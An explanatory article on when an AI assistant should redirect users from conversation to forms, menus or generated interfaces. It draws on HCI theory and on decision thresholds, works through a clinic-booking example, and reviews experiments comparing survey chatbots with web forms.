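# When an AI assistant should steer users away from conversation toward structured interfaces

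## Conversation, forms, menus and direct tools

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary words and, in most current products, answers them with a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text. Designers call this a conversational interface because the user states a goal freely and the program replies in turns. Most other software has a structured interface, such as a form, menu, dashboard or editor, which shows the possible inputs or actions in advance. Many assistants can now move users from conversation to a structured interface by putting buttons into the chat, writing a small interactive page for a single request, or sending the user to another website. Any such move is a redirect. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, were arguing about when a redirect helps long before language models existed.

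### One request, handled four ways

Suppose someone tells an assistant that their knee has hurt for two weeks and they want to see a doctor next week, any day but Tuesday. To book the appointment, the clinic needs separate fields for the patient's name, date of birth, reason for the visit, clinician, day, time and phone number. Someone has to turn the message into those fields, and it matters a good deal who does it.

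In free dialogue, the assistant uses only text. It picks out the knee and the days from the patient's first message, asks for what is missing, offers a few free times and confirms the one the patient chooses. The model organizes the information into fields during the conversation, and the patient never sees them. The patient still has to judge what would count as a useful answer and keep track of what has already been settled.

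An in-chat form puts a day picker, a list of free times and a box for the phone number into the conversation. A designer has decided beforehand which fields a booking has. The model chooses when to show the form and fills in what the patient has already mentioned. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) describes two technical standards for this. Google's A2UI lets an assistant send a description of the components, which the chat application draws in its own style. MCP Apps, from Anthropic and OpenAI, lets an outside service supply an interactive page that opens inside the chat.

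A generated interface is built by the model for the user's goal, so nobody has designed the page in advance. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that responds with a new interface, where a chatbot would put text into a fixed window. The system first specifies the goal and the features it requires, then draws up a formal plan, and then writes the code of a web page from that plan. The plan contains a graph of the views a user can move between and, for each component, a finite state machine, which lists the component's possible states and the events that change them. For the sore knee, the result might be a page with next week's free times beside a map of clinics. Because the model does all the structuring, it can also make mistakes in the interface, such as leaving out a field or including a button that does nothing.

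A handoff sends the patient to the clinic's own booking page. The clinic's staff have already structured that page, and they may have built in information the model lacks, such as which visits need a referral. But the patient has to open the page, perhaps log in, and type the same details again unless the link carries them over.

### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gave designers terms for this division of labour by describing two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and what the system will accept, and crossing it means working out how to tell the system. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know, and crossing it means working out what the system has done. The more of this work the user has to do, the wider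 the gulf is for that user.

Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate by mental subtraction. Displaying the rate removes that work. Similarly, if the clinic's message confirms only that the office has received the request, the patient still doesn't know whether an appointment exists. A calendar entry for Thursday at 10:20 shows that it does.

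The two gulfs were part of an attempt to explain why direct manipulation software felt so easy to use. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had named this style, in which the user acts on a visible object, for example by dragging or selecting it, instead of describing the action in words. By his definition, the object stays on display, the user works on it through physical actions or labelled buttons, and each step is quick, reversible and visible in its effect. Dragging an appointment from Wednesday to Thursday meets all of these conditions, and the user can drag it back if Thursday turns out to be wrong.

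Hutchins and colleagues split the distance across each gulf into two parts. Semantic distance depends on whether the interface can express what the user wants, and whether it can do so briefly. A calendar with days and hours but no way to mark a visit as urgent is semantically distant for a worried patient. Articulatory distance depends on how closely the physical action resembles what it means. Touching the 10:20 slot resembles choosing that time more than typing the digits does.

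They also contrasted two metaphors for a computer. Under the conversation metaphor, user and system talk about a world that isn't on the screen. Under the model-world metaphor, the screen is the world, and the user acts in it. In a conversation, people can refer to what somebody said earlier, but they cannot operate on it. If an assistant lists five free times in a paragraph of text, the patient has to type one of them back. If each time is a button, the assistant's output can become the patient's next input. According to the 1985 article, this doesn't require pictures or icons; words are enough if they behave like objects. A row of buttons inside a chat can therefore provide some of a calendar's functions.

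The same article acknowledges that direct manipulation handles repetition and variables poorly, as well as the difference between one item and a whole class of items. A user can request six weekly physiotherapy sessions, all after work and none in the school holidays, in one sentence in a chat, but entering them in a calendar takes many clicks. A visible interface also doesn't help people who do not understand the task itself. Someone who cannot tell whether a painful knee calls for a family doctor, a physiotherapist or a surgeon gains little from a menu that lists all three, but an assistant might be able to identify the right one by asking two or three questions.

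An interface built closely around one kind of task makes that task easy, but it also makes other tasks awkward or impossible. Hutchins and colleagues compared a piano with a violin. The piano is more direct for producing a middle C, since the player only has to find the key, but the violin is more direct for shaping the note with vibrato, because the player touches the string. On this view, it makes little sense to call a form or a chat direct without naming the task.

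### What chat makes easier, and what it hides

Language models change the gulf of execution more than any earlier interface did. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that they narrow it by removing the need to find the right command or control. The user states an intention and the system works out the actions. This helps a patient who needs a step-free entrance, a doctor who speaks Portuguese and an appointment after the school run, since few booking pages have a field for each of these.

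The user must still form an intention, and may not have a complete one. Norman's standard model of interaction has seven stages, from setting a goal to checking the result against it. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that design research largely took the second stage, forming an intention, as given. In a chat, most of the user's work happens at that stage. They call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps: users may not know what the system can do, how best to instruct it, or what to expect back. A patient may not know that the assistant can see the clinic's live calendar or add them to a cancellation list, and so never ask. The chat has widened the first gulf for that patient, though nothing on the screen looks difficult.

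*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this analysis and names two remedies, interfaces that support the user better and models that understand the user better. Better models should weaken the case for redirects over time, at least where the problem is vague wording. They help less when the patient has not seen the options. A model may correctly infer that "later in the week" means Thursday or Friday, but the patient still does not know that Friday is almost empty.

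Psychologists distinguish recall, producing something from memory, from recognition, picking it out when it is in view. Recognition is usually easier and more reliable, which interface designers have long treated as a reason to show options. Xie and Xie base much of their criticism of chat on this distinction. They argue that an empty text box requires recall at every turn, like the old command line, where users had to remember what the machine could do before they could ask for it. A filter marked "evening appointments" shows a patient that the clinic has evening hours and that the search can be restricted to them. In a text exchange, the patient has to think of evenings unprompted and then write a message about them.

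Chat also tends to hide the state of the task, which widens the second gulf. The first rule in Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a widely used checklist for designers, is that a system should keep users informed about what is going on. A chat transcript keeps messages in the order they were written, so if the patient moves the visit from Wednesday to Thursday, asks about parking and then changes the phone number, the details of the current booking are spread over a dozen messages and the patient has to piece them together. Language models can also produce different output for the same request, which Subramonyam and colleagues expect to make results harder to interpret and check.

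Xie and Xie argue that chat meets none of Shneiderman's conditions for direct manipulation. That is a fair description of bare text, but chat doesn't have to hide as much as this suggests. An assistant can list the free days before the user asks and end each reply with a summary of the current booking. That summary takes time to read and goes out of date with the next change, which hardly matters with three fields but matters a lot with thirty. Xie and Xie themselves prefer plain text for factual questions and short clarifications, and they keep a text box open beside every generated interface because, they argue, no interface can anticipate everything a user will want.

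### Who leads the exchange

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system may lead, and the lead can pass back and forth. This falls between an ordinary form, which fixes the agenda, and an empty text box, which leaves it to the user. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an early system of this kind at Microsoft that closely resembles the clinic example. When the user opened an email, LookOut searched the text for a meeting, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If it could not identify a day, it displayed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. As a result, even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

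LookOut also had to decide whether to wait, ask whether the user wanted help, or go ahead. It based this decision on the probability that the user wanted to schedule something and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting. Users kept control because they could call the system up from an icon on the screen and could set it to act only when they did. Horvitz concluded from this design that a system unsure of the user's goal does better to offer less and get it right.

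Horvitz was trying to reconcile two camps, which Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had represented in debates at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the published record of those debates, is still a good guide to the disagreement. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users can see, predict and control, so that they can take responsibility for the outcome. Maes wanted software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf.

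Shneiderman's best argument came from a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until the authorities decided on their treatment. The researchers first took some odd lines in the chart for a software bug, but clicking on the points showed a group of drug arrests from one county on a single day. Nobody had asked about drug arrests, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. On a smaller scale, a patient looking at a whole week of free appointments may notice one that suits them better than any they would have requested.

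Maes replied that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would still want somebody else to do it. Good controls do not give people the time or interest to do a task, and people with too much to do have to delegate. This argument is hard to rebut because it gives people a reason to avoid visible interfaces even if everything Shneiderman claimed for them is true. Many patients, for example, want an appointment without having to browse a calendar.

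By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its title suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive methods could run hidden beneath a predictable interface. Maes attributed their remaining disagreement to the fact that Shneiderman mostly designed for trained professionals with well-organised data, while she had in mind untrained people using the disorganised web. An assistant open to the public serves both kinds of user.

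Shneiderman counted natural language among the failures of interface design and cited commercial products that had already disappeared, but chat has since become the usual way to reach an AI agent. The dispute over control continues, and *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) places today's language-model agents within it. The choice of metaphor also persists. Johnson and Roberts discussed it in *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical display. They remarked that direct manipulation leads people to think of a computer as a tool, while natural language leads them to think of it as an assistant or coworker.

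Maes deliberately chose tasks in which a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, would do little harm, but a wrong medical appointment can cost a patient a morning's pay or delay a diagnosis. This is a reason to let the assistant search for a suitable time, then show the final day, time and clinician where the patient can check and change them.

Where to divide it varies from person to person. An assistant can miss a redirect, leaving the patient typing when a calendar would have served better, or redirect needlessly, moving someone whom one more message would have served at least as well. Somebody therefore has to judge, for each request, whether conversation, a form, a menu or a direct tool serves the user's goal. The user could do this by asking for a calendar or declining one, the designer by setting a rule in advance, or the model by deciding during the conversation.

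## Estimating when dialogue costs the user more

To choose between conversation and a structured interface, an assistant has to forecast how much time each would take the user and how many mistakes each would lead to, from the latest message onward. It can make most of this forecast before its first reply and revise it if the conversation later shows signs of trouble. A workable procedure has four steps.

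1. List the fields the task needs, and cross out those that the message, the user's account or an earlier turn already answers.
2. Check what remains against the task features described below, including the ones that favour conversation.
3. Estimate the time and the likely errors for each available route, such as one question per turn, one long message, an empty form or a form with the known answers already in it.
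4. Estimate the probability that structure would serve this user better, and redirect only if it exceeds a threshold that depends on what a good redirect gains and a bad one costs.

### Features of the task

The number of fields is the easiest feature to measure. When the assistant asks for one thing at a time, each field takes a full turn, in which the user reads a question, types an answer and waits for the next question. On a form, the user reads the page once and then spends a few seconds on each field. The count should include only the fields still unfilled. If the patient with the sore knee has given everything except a phone number, asking for the number is quicker than showing any form. *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search* (Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas, 2022) treats the time spent on a clarifying question as worthwhile only if the answer improves the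 results. In the paper's model, a good first message leaves little for further questions to improve, so they mostly add time.

It also matters whether a designer can list the options in advance. That is possible for next week's free appointments, but not for all the ways a knee can hurt. According to *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, a review of speech interfaces, direct manipulation should work well when the objects are on the screen, there are not too many of them, and the user knows which one they want. If a list has 200 files, describing the right one may be quicker than scrolling to it.

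Structured interfaces are more precise than dialogue when the user judges a value by eye or the system accepts only certain values. Cropping a photograph through dialogue takes many rounds of "a little more to the left". A date picker prevents invalid dates such as 31 June and avoids confusion over whether "next Friday" means this week or the week after. But if the user already knows the exact value, such as a date of birth, typing it is as precise as selecting it.

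Comparing options is hard in a chat because they arrive one after another, and the user has to remember the first while reading the fourth. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, says dashboards give users a lasting overview and access to several pieces of information at once. It also predicts that conversation will save people the work of searching, navigating and combining information. A patient comparing five clinics by distance, waiting time and opening hours therefore needs a table, though a one-sentence answer is enough for someone who only wants the nearest clinic.

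Repeated use spreads the effort of learning an interface over many visits. Someone who books physiotherapy every week soon learns the clinic's page, while someone who books once a year has to relearn it each time. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the appeal of natural language could fade as people became proficient with a graphical interface. An assistant can take this into account if it knows how often the user does the task, which it usually can't tell from a single message.

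A difference in error rates between conversation and a structured interface matters more when each error does more harm. It matters little for a draft letter and a good deal for a medical booking. Users may not switch to a more visible interface on their own when the stakes rise. Dizon and colleagues gave 73 students sixteen tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts, and two of the three groups could use a chat assistant. In those groups, chat use did not differ significantly by type of operation, and students used it no less for deleting records than for updating them.

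It is harder to tell from a message whether the user can yet say what they want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that people often leave out detail that the model needs. A patient who writes only "I need an appointment" may know exactly which day and doctor they want, and a form can then collect those details quickly. But the patient may not yet know which kind of clinician to see, in which case the assistant needs to ask questions first.

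Clarifying questions also save more time when the user needs several documents rather than one. In *Analysing Mixed Initiatives and Search Strategies during Conversational Search*, Aliannejadi, Kanoulas and colleagues (2021) simulated over 12 million search sessions, using turn times they had measured on crowd workers. A simulated searcher needed 791 seconds to find nine relevant documents if the system asked nothing, and 407 seconds if it asked five clarifying questions before showing each set of results. Asking first cut the time to find a single document only from 96 seconds to 89.

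Conversation is clearly better for some requests, such as a series of bookings under one condition, which a calendar handles poorly. Cohen (1992), in *The Role Of Natural Language In A Multimodal Interface*, adds requests that involve objects not on the screen, relations in time, or the context of the exchange so far. A standing instruction, such as telling colleagues whenever the user is going to be late, concerns events that haven't happened yet, so there is nothing on the screen to click.

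The user's situation can matter as much as the task. Speech suits people whose hands or eyes are busy, and a small screen leaves little room for a form. Dizon and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a conversational search tool helped people with low literacy find health information they could not find with a conventional search form. For these users, a form that looks efficient to its designer may be slower than conversation, or may not work at all.

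### An illustrative booking

Suppose the clinic also wants an insurance number, which brings the booking to eight fields. The times and error rates that follow are illustrative.

If the assistant asks for one field per turn and each turn takes 15 seconds, the conversation lasts 8 × 15 = 120 seconds. The form takes 50 seconds. Suppose each field has a 3% chance of an error in the chat and a 1% chance on the form, where the patient sees all the answers together. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.97⁸ = 21.6% in the chat and 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% on the form. If fixing the errors takes 60 seconds, regardless of how many there are, repairs add an average of 13 seconds to the chat and 5 to the form, for totals of about 133 and 55 seconds.

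If the patient instead types all eight facts in one message, which takes 40 seconds, the chat time falls to about 53 seconds at the same error rate and the form's advantage disappears. Nearly all of that advantage came from turn-taking, so an assistant can remove it by asking for everything at once, without showing a form.

The assistant often has to choose after such a message has arrived, when the patient has already spent the 40 seconds. Booking straight away then takes the patient another 13 seconds on average, all for repairs. An empty form takes 55 seconds, mostly for retyping. The assistant could also copy the eight facts into a form and ask the patient to check them. If checking takes 10 seconds and catches two mistakes in three, the error rate drops to 1% per field and the average time, including repairs, is about 15 seconds.

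With a 60-second repair, that check takes slightly more time than it saves, but it saves time overall once a repair takes longer than about 72 seconds. If the patient loses ten minutes to a mistake, the expected times are 130 seconds for booking straight away, 96 for the empty form and 56 for the prefilled one. The prefilled form is fastest because the patient describes the booking in words and checks it by eye. Users of Cohen's Shoptalk, a decision-support system for manufacturing, similarly described objects and times in language, while direct manipulation helped to settle what a pronoun or a follow-up request referred to.

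Measurements suggest that the example may overestimate how long chat takes. In a study by Aliannejadi and colleagues, crowd workers took 29.3 seconds to write a query but only 8.3 seconds to respond to a follow-up question or suggestion. At that speed, the eight questions take 66 seconds, and the total with repairs is 79 seconds.

The 3% error rate may also be too high. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a voice system that fills in forms from clinical calls. Human reviewers checked a random 2.5% of its calls in two periods of late 2025 and had to correct 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields. At the higher rate, an eight-field booking has about a 1.4% chance of containing an error, and the single message takes 41 seconds, compared with 55 for the empty form. However, such an audit cannot catch a patient naming the wrong day, a mistake the patient might notice when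 looking at a calendar. The arithmetic also treats errors as independent. If one misunderstood sentence causes errors in three fields, fewer bookings contain an error than the formula predicts, but each of those needs more correction.

### From estimates to a threshold

In 1999, Horvitz described how LookOut calculates whether to act or wait. The user either has a given goal, such as scheduling a meeting, or doesn't, and the program either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Weighting these utilities by the probability that the user has the goal gives the expected utilities of acting and waiting. Both are straight lines when plotted against that probability, and the program should act when the probability is above the point where the lines cross.

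For redirects, let *p* be the probability that structure serves the user better, *G* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it does not, and *S* the switching cost, which the user pays either way. Staying in conversation is the baseline and counts as zero. A redirect is worth *G* − *S* with probability *p* and −(*L* + *S*) with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

*p*(*G* − *S*) − (1 − *p*)(*L* + *S*) = *p*(*G* + *L*) − (*L* + *S*).

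This is positive when

*p* > (*L* + *S*) / (*G* + *L*).

In the booking with one question per turn, the form saves 133 − 55 seconds, so *G* is 78. Suppose that an unsuitable form wastes 40 seconds of the patient's time and that switching takes 10. A good redirect then saves 68 seconds overall and a bad one wastes 50, so the threshold is 50/118, or 0.42. The assistant should therefore redirect even if it thinks the form is slightly more likely to fail than to help.

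| Change to the example | *G* (seconds) | *L* (seconds) | *S* (seconds) | Redirect if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 40 | 10 | 0.42 |
| A repair takes ten minutes | 153 | 40 | 10 | 0.26 |
| An unsuitable form costs two minutes | 78 | 120 | 10 | 0.66 |
| The patient needs only 8.3 seconds per turn | 25 | 40 | 10 | 0.77 |
| Switching takes 45 seconds because of a login | 78 | 40 | 45 | 0.72 |

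Serious errors therefore lower the threshold when the form prevents them, for example by showing the patient the final date, and raise it when the form causes them, for example by making the patient choose a reason for the visit that leads to the wrong clinic. If *S* is larger than *G*, the threshold exceeds 1 and no degree of confidence justifies a redirect. This is the case when the patient has already sent all eight facts and the form would be empty.

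Horvitz also describes how the threshold should change with the user's circumstances. It should rise when the user is concentrating on another task, because unwanted help then does more harm. It should fall when a larger screen leaves room for an extra window, or when the user is in a hurry and going without help would hurt them more.

The program can also ask the user. In Horvitz's account, asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the service, and worse when the user does. The program therefore has two thresholds. It waits below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. In the booking example, suppose that asking "Would you like a form for this?" takes 8 seconds and that the patient always answers correctly. Asking is then better than staying in conversation once *p* exceeds 8/68, or 0.12, and better than redirecting without asking until *p* reaches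 1 − 8/50, or 0.84.

That range is suspiciously wide, since a patient who hasn't seen the form can't always tell whether it would help. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) warns against asking questions by default, because an irrelevant question is as bad as a mediocre answer and often worse. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, adds that a question has no value as information if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. An assistant that would show the form regardless of the patient's reply should therefore skip the question.

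### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures only time, but people also want other things from an exchange, such as learning. Someone who works through a budget in a spreadsheet may learn things about their spending that a finished answer would not teach them. But a patient who talks through the choice between a physiotherapist and a surgeon may learn something that a booking form leaves out.

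Enjoyment can also outweigh speed. *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication* reports an experiment in which people looked up information in a database of 240 entries. They strongly preferred speaking to scrolling, even though speaking took longer overall.

Effects on dignity are harder to measure in seconds. A form may make people choose a category that misdescribes them, but ticking a box may be easier than describing an embarrassing symptom. Riefle and Benz, in *User Preferences for Interaction Modalities*, asked 132 people to choose between a text chatbot and a voice assistant. 74% chose text for a sensitive task, and 58% chose speech for a less sensitive one. The experiment did not include forms, so it offers only an analogy, but it shows that the same person may want a different channel when the subject is private.

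Tang and colleagues add the long-term benefits that the user would endorse to the calculation and subtract penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy. They treat permission as a separate requirement, so saving time can never justify acting without it. In the clinic example, the assistant is not allowed to send the patient's details to another website just because the form there is faster.

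They also identify two weaknesses of a fixed threshold. Two redirects may be equally likely to meet a need but differ in value, because one leads to a better form or does less harm if it is wrong. The formula also gives staying in conversation a value of zero, but it can be worth more because the assistant can still redirect later, once the user has said more. This is a reason not to redirect in the first turn if the next message is likely to make the right choice clear.

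The least reliable number in the calculation is *p*. Preference studies provide a starting point for estimating it. Chen and colleagues found that evaluators' preference for a generated interface over a chat reply varied by subject, from 50% for advanced machine learning to 93.8% for data analysis. But each subject contributed only ten of the 100 requests, the evaluators agreed only moderately, and a preference doesn't establish that the user would finish the task sooner. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a chatbot was clearly faster than a dashboard in two of four tasks, with no clear difference in the others, so a rule based on one task might be wrong for the rest.

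Whether a user is better off with dialogue may depend more on the user than on the request. In the experiment by Dizon and colleagues, differences between participants accounted for about half the variance in use of the chat assistant. Telling one group to rely on the assistant as much as possible raised its use only modestly. Average task times did not differ significantly between the groups, though the assistant saved clicks. A probability estimated from the message alone will therefore be wrong for many users, and a record of what the user chose last time may be better evidence. LookOut let people set the two thresholds themselves.

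Small errors in *p* lose the user little time, even when they change the assistant's choice. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which trains a controller to predict the success, cost and risk of each action an agent could take, warns that accurate predictions can still miss the small differences that decide which action ranks first. In the booking example, a redirect at a true *p* of 0.45 saves only about 3 seconds on average, so missing it hardly matters. Large errors are more serious. If the assistant estimates 0.8 and the true value is 0.2, the patient loses an average of 26 seconds to the redirect.

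Designers can also reduce the harm from wrong guesses, which Horvitz lists among his principles. For example, the form could appear inside the chat with the text box still open, so that a patient who doesn't want the form can keep typing. If that reduces *L* to 5 seconds and *S* to 2 while *G* stays at 78, the threshold falls from 0.42 to 0.08, and a rough estimate of *p* is enough to decide.

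## Collecting information from users by chat or by form

Survey researchers have run most of the experiments that compare chat with forms, because they need careful answers from people who gain little by giving them. Typically, one group answers questions on a web page and another answers the same questions in a chat window. A patient booking an appointment has more reason to get the answers right than someone filling in a questionnaire for a small payment, so careless answers are probably less of a problem for an assistant than in these studies. But how long people take, how much they write and whether they finish matter in both settings.

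Nearly all of these results date from before 2025 and are best read as history. Most of the chatbots followed a script. A designer had written every question and branch in advance, and the program did little with an answer except check that it was valid. A chatbot built on a language model can interpret a free-form reply and ask about it. Experiments with scripted chatbots are therefore still useful evidence about the chat format, but not about how well a current assistant could use it.

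### Time

Chat took longer than forms in every comparison here that recorded completion times. Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019), in *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, gave 117 South Korean teenagers an 86-item questionnaire about internet use, either on a web page or through Facebook Messenger. They averaged 17 and a half minutes on the page and nearly 27 minutes in the chat. Beam (2023), in *Social media as a recruitment and data collection tool*, surveyed schoolteachers in the Philippines during the pandemic and found median completion times of 18 minutes for a web form and 28 for a chatbot.

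In *Comparing chatbots and online surveys for (longitudinal) data collection* (2024), Zarouali, Araujo and colleagues asked 304 members of a Dutch research panel to answer a short survey about the news every day for two weeks. One group used a web page and the other used a chatbot on Skype. On the first day, the survey took about 260 seconds on the web page and about 131 seconds longer with the chatbot.

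In all three experiments, chat took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as a form. In the eight-field booking example, asking one question per turn took 2.4 times as long, which may exaggerate the time a form saves. The gap can shrink with practice. Zarouali and colleagues measured response times on five of the fourteen days, and the chatbot's disadvantage fell by about 42 seconds from each of these days to the next.

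Beam attributes the extra time to the chatbot showing one question at a time. Some designers slow the chat on purpose. Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, made the messages in their chat survey appear one by one so that people could not rush through the questions. A survey researcher may welcome the delay as a sign that respondents are paying attention, but it wastes the time of someone who only wants to book an appointment.

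### Careless answers to fixed questions

The main argument for survey chatbots is that they reduce satisficing, which is giving a good-enough answer to avoid the effort of finding the right one. A common symptom is straightlining, or choosing the same option, such as "agree", for every item in a list.

Researchers often measure this with an index of how much a person's answers vary. In the version Beam uses, *pᵢ* is the share of a person's answers that fall on point *i* of the scale, and the index is

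*D* = 1 − Σ *pᵢ*².

Someone who chooses "agree" for all ten items scores 1 − 1² = 0, while someone who chooses "agree" six times and "disagree" four times scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. A higher score is supposed to mean more careful answering.

Kim and colleagues used an index of this kind to test the effects of platform and wording. Half the teenagers on each platform got the questionnaire's original formal wording, while the other half got a casual version with abbreviations, emojis and encouragement between sections. Among the 106 who finished, the average index with casual wording was 0.62 in the chat and 0.50 on the web page. With formal wording it was 0.52 and 0.53, which is no real difference. Moving formal questions into a chat window therefore did not raise the index, even though it split the web survey's grids into separate questions. Casual wording did not raise it on the web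 page either, so the gain came only from using casual wording in the chat.

Celino and Re Calegari found a similar pattern when they asked 300 people recruited online why they did paid online tasks. The index was 0.65 on an ordinary form, 0.62 in a chat with the same formal statements, and 0.68 in a chat with informal ones. They suspect that the formal chat scored lowest because the answer buttons always appeared in the same place, so people could keep clicking without moving the mouse. The informal chat also replaced the uniform agreement scale with a mix of buttons, stars and sliders, and this variety may have contributed as much to its higher score as the friendlier wording did.

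The index has a more basic weakness, which is that it measures variety rather than accuracy. Someone who clicks at random through ten items on a five-point scale will score 0.72 on average, higher than any group in either experiment. A teacher with no anxiety symptoms who truthfully answers "not at all" to every anxiety question will score zero.

Other measures also favour chat, though less consistently. In Beam's experiment, straightlining was about 11 percentage points less common with the chatbot than with the web form, and the share of questions that teachers skipped or answered with "don't know" was 3 points lower. When Zarouali and colleagues included an item that told people which answer to select, 62% selected it in the chat and 50% on the web page. But answers to related questions were less consistent in the chat, where Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was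 0.80 compared with 0.88 on the web page. The lower figure isn't clear evidence of worse data, because straightlining produces identical answers, which can raise alpha.

On balance, a well-written chat probably makes people somewhat more attentive to long lists of similar rating questions. This matters to a survey company, but much less to an assistant collecting a name, a date of birth and a phone number, because nobody can answer those by choosing the same rating every time.

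### Starting, finishing and liking it

In Beam's experiment, the largest of these trials, teachers who clicked on a Facebook advertisement were sent at random to either a chatbot inside Facebook's messaging app or a web form on another site. Of those who clicked, 48% completed the survey by chat and 29% on the form. The most useful result for assistants is that this gap arose almost entirely before people agreed to take part. Among those who agreed, 76% finished by chat and 74% on the form.

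Most of the difference arose before people answered any questions. Roughly three quarters of those who abandoned the web form left between clicking on the advertisement and giving a first answer. About half of everyone sent to the form left without answering anything, compared with about a fifth in the chat. Beam concludes that the move to an external website was the obstacle.

This is evidence against an assistant sending users to a form outside the conversation, not against forms themselves. A form that opens inside the conversation might avoid most of the loss, although Beam did not test one. The size of the loss also depends on how much people want what the form leads to. Someone who idly clicks on an unpaid survey gives up more easily than someone seeking help for a painful knee.

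Randomisation also doesn't fully rule out bias in Beam's comparisons of answer quality, because they include only people who finished. Many people who finished by chat would probably have dropped out of the web form, so the two groups of finishers may differ in ways that the statistical controls for age, gender and education don't capture. In the first round, for example, 91% of those who finished by chat owned a smartphone or tablet, compared with 82% of those who finished the form.

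Chat had no such advantage in the Dutch study, where everyone had already joined a research panel. Participation declined steadily in both groups and was similar for most of the two weeks, but on the last day 26% of the web group responded, compared with 11% of the chatbot group.

People's opinions of the two formats conflict even more. Celino and Re Calegari had 200 people complete two versions of a questionnaire about mobile banking, a chat with seven questions and a form with 21. About 81% preferred the chat, but the difference in length makes this result nearly useless for comparing the formats. In a separate test, where each person saw only one version, people rated the chat as more interesting and less boring but also as slightly longer, even though it had a third as many questions. Some disliked the chat's forced friendliness, and one called it condescending.

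Kim and colleagues found that casual wording made a survey more enjoyable but that the platform made no significant difference. The Dutch panel members enjoyed the chatbot less than the web page and thought it less useful and less secure. The chatbot they used had no buttons, so they had to answer multiple-choice questions by typing an option or its number, and the program asked again if it could not match their answer. In the experiments by Beam and by Celino and Re Calegari, people could answer such questions by pressing a button.

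These details explain much of the disagreement. The chatbots that did well offered buttons, ran in an app people were already using, or had a lively script, and people used each of them once. The one that did badly made people type on Skype every day for two weeks, long enough for any novelty to wear off. Celino and Re Calegari concede that novelty may have helped their chat. One fairly safe conclusion is that a chatbot asking closed questions should show the possible answers as in-chat controls.

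### Answers in the user's own words

People write shorter answers to open questions from a scripted chatbot than they do in a form. In the Dutch study, each day began with an open question about the most important news. Answers on the first day averaged about seven words, and those in the chat were about two words shorter. The gap grew over the two weeks. Toepoel, Lugtig and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting surveys to the modern world*, also found shorter open answers in a survey that looked like a messaging app than in an ordinary web survey. The messenger version also took longer, with no difference in dropout and no clear sign that people liked it more.

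*Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?* (Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis, 2024) reports the same effect for customer reviews. In the first of two experiments, people gave shorter and poorer reviews to a chatbot than on a web form, although the chatbot may have seemed more efficient. Satisfaction did not differ. Adding structure then improved the reviews on the form. It also made the chatbot reviews longer and reduced their loss of quality, but it did not make people more satisfied and may have made the process less efficient.

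Their explanation is that people associate chat with quick, casual remarks and forms with considered answers, and write accordingly without noticing. Zarouali and colleagues likewise suggest that people reply to a chatbot as briefly as they would to a friend. If this is right, a better language model will not by itself make people's first replies longer, because the brevity comes from the user's habits.

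But a model can ask users to expand on their answers. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this with about 600 people. Half answered mostly open questions in an ordinary online survey, and the other half talked to a chatbot that interpreted their replies and followed up on them. People gave the chatbot answers that were more informative, relevant, specific and clear. This seems to contradict the findings on scripted chatbots, but either the chat format or the follow-up questions could have produced the gain.

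Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, come closer to separating the two. In July 2024 they surveyed 1,800 Americans on a single chat platform and varied only what the chatbot did with the answers. One group got no follow-up questions. In a second group, a language model sorted each open-ended answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. In a third, the model could ask one follow-up per question, usually a request for more detail.

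Human coders who did not know which group an answer came from then judged the answers on two topics, the country's most important issue and the state of the economy. Follow-up questions made the answers substantially more specific and better explained. The answers were no less concise, and the other measures of quality did not change. Everyone was in a chat, so the improvement came from the follow-up questions rather than the format.

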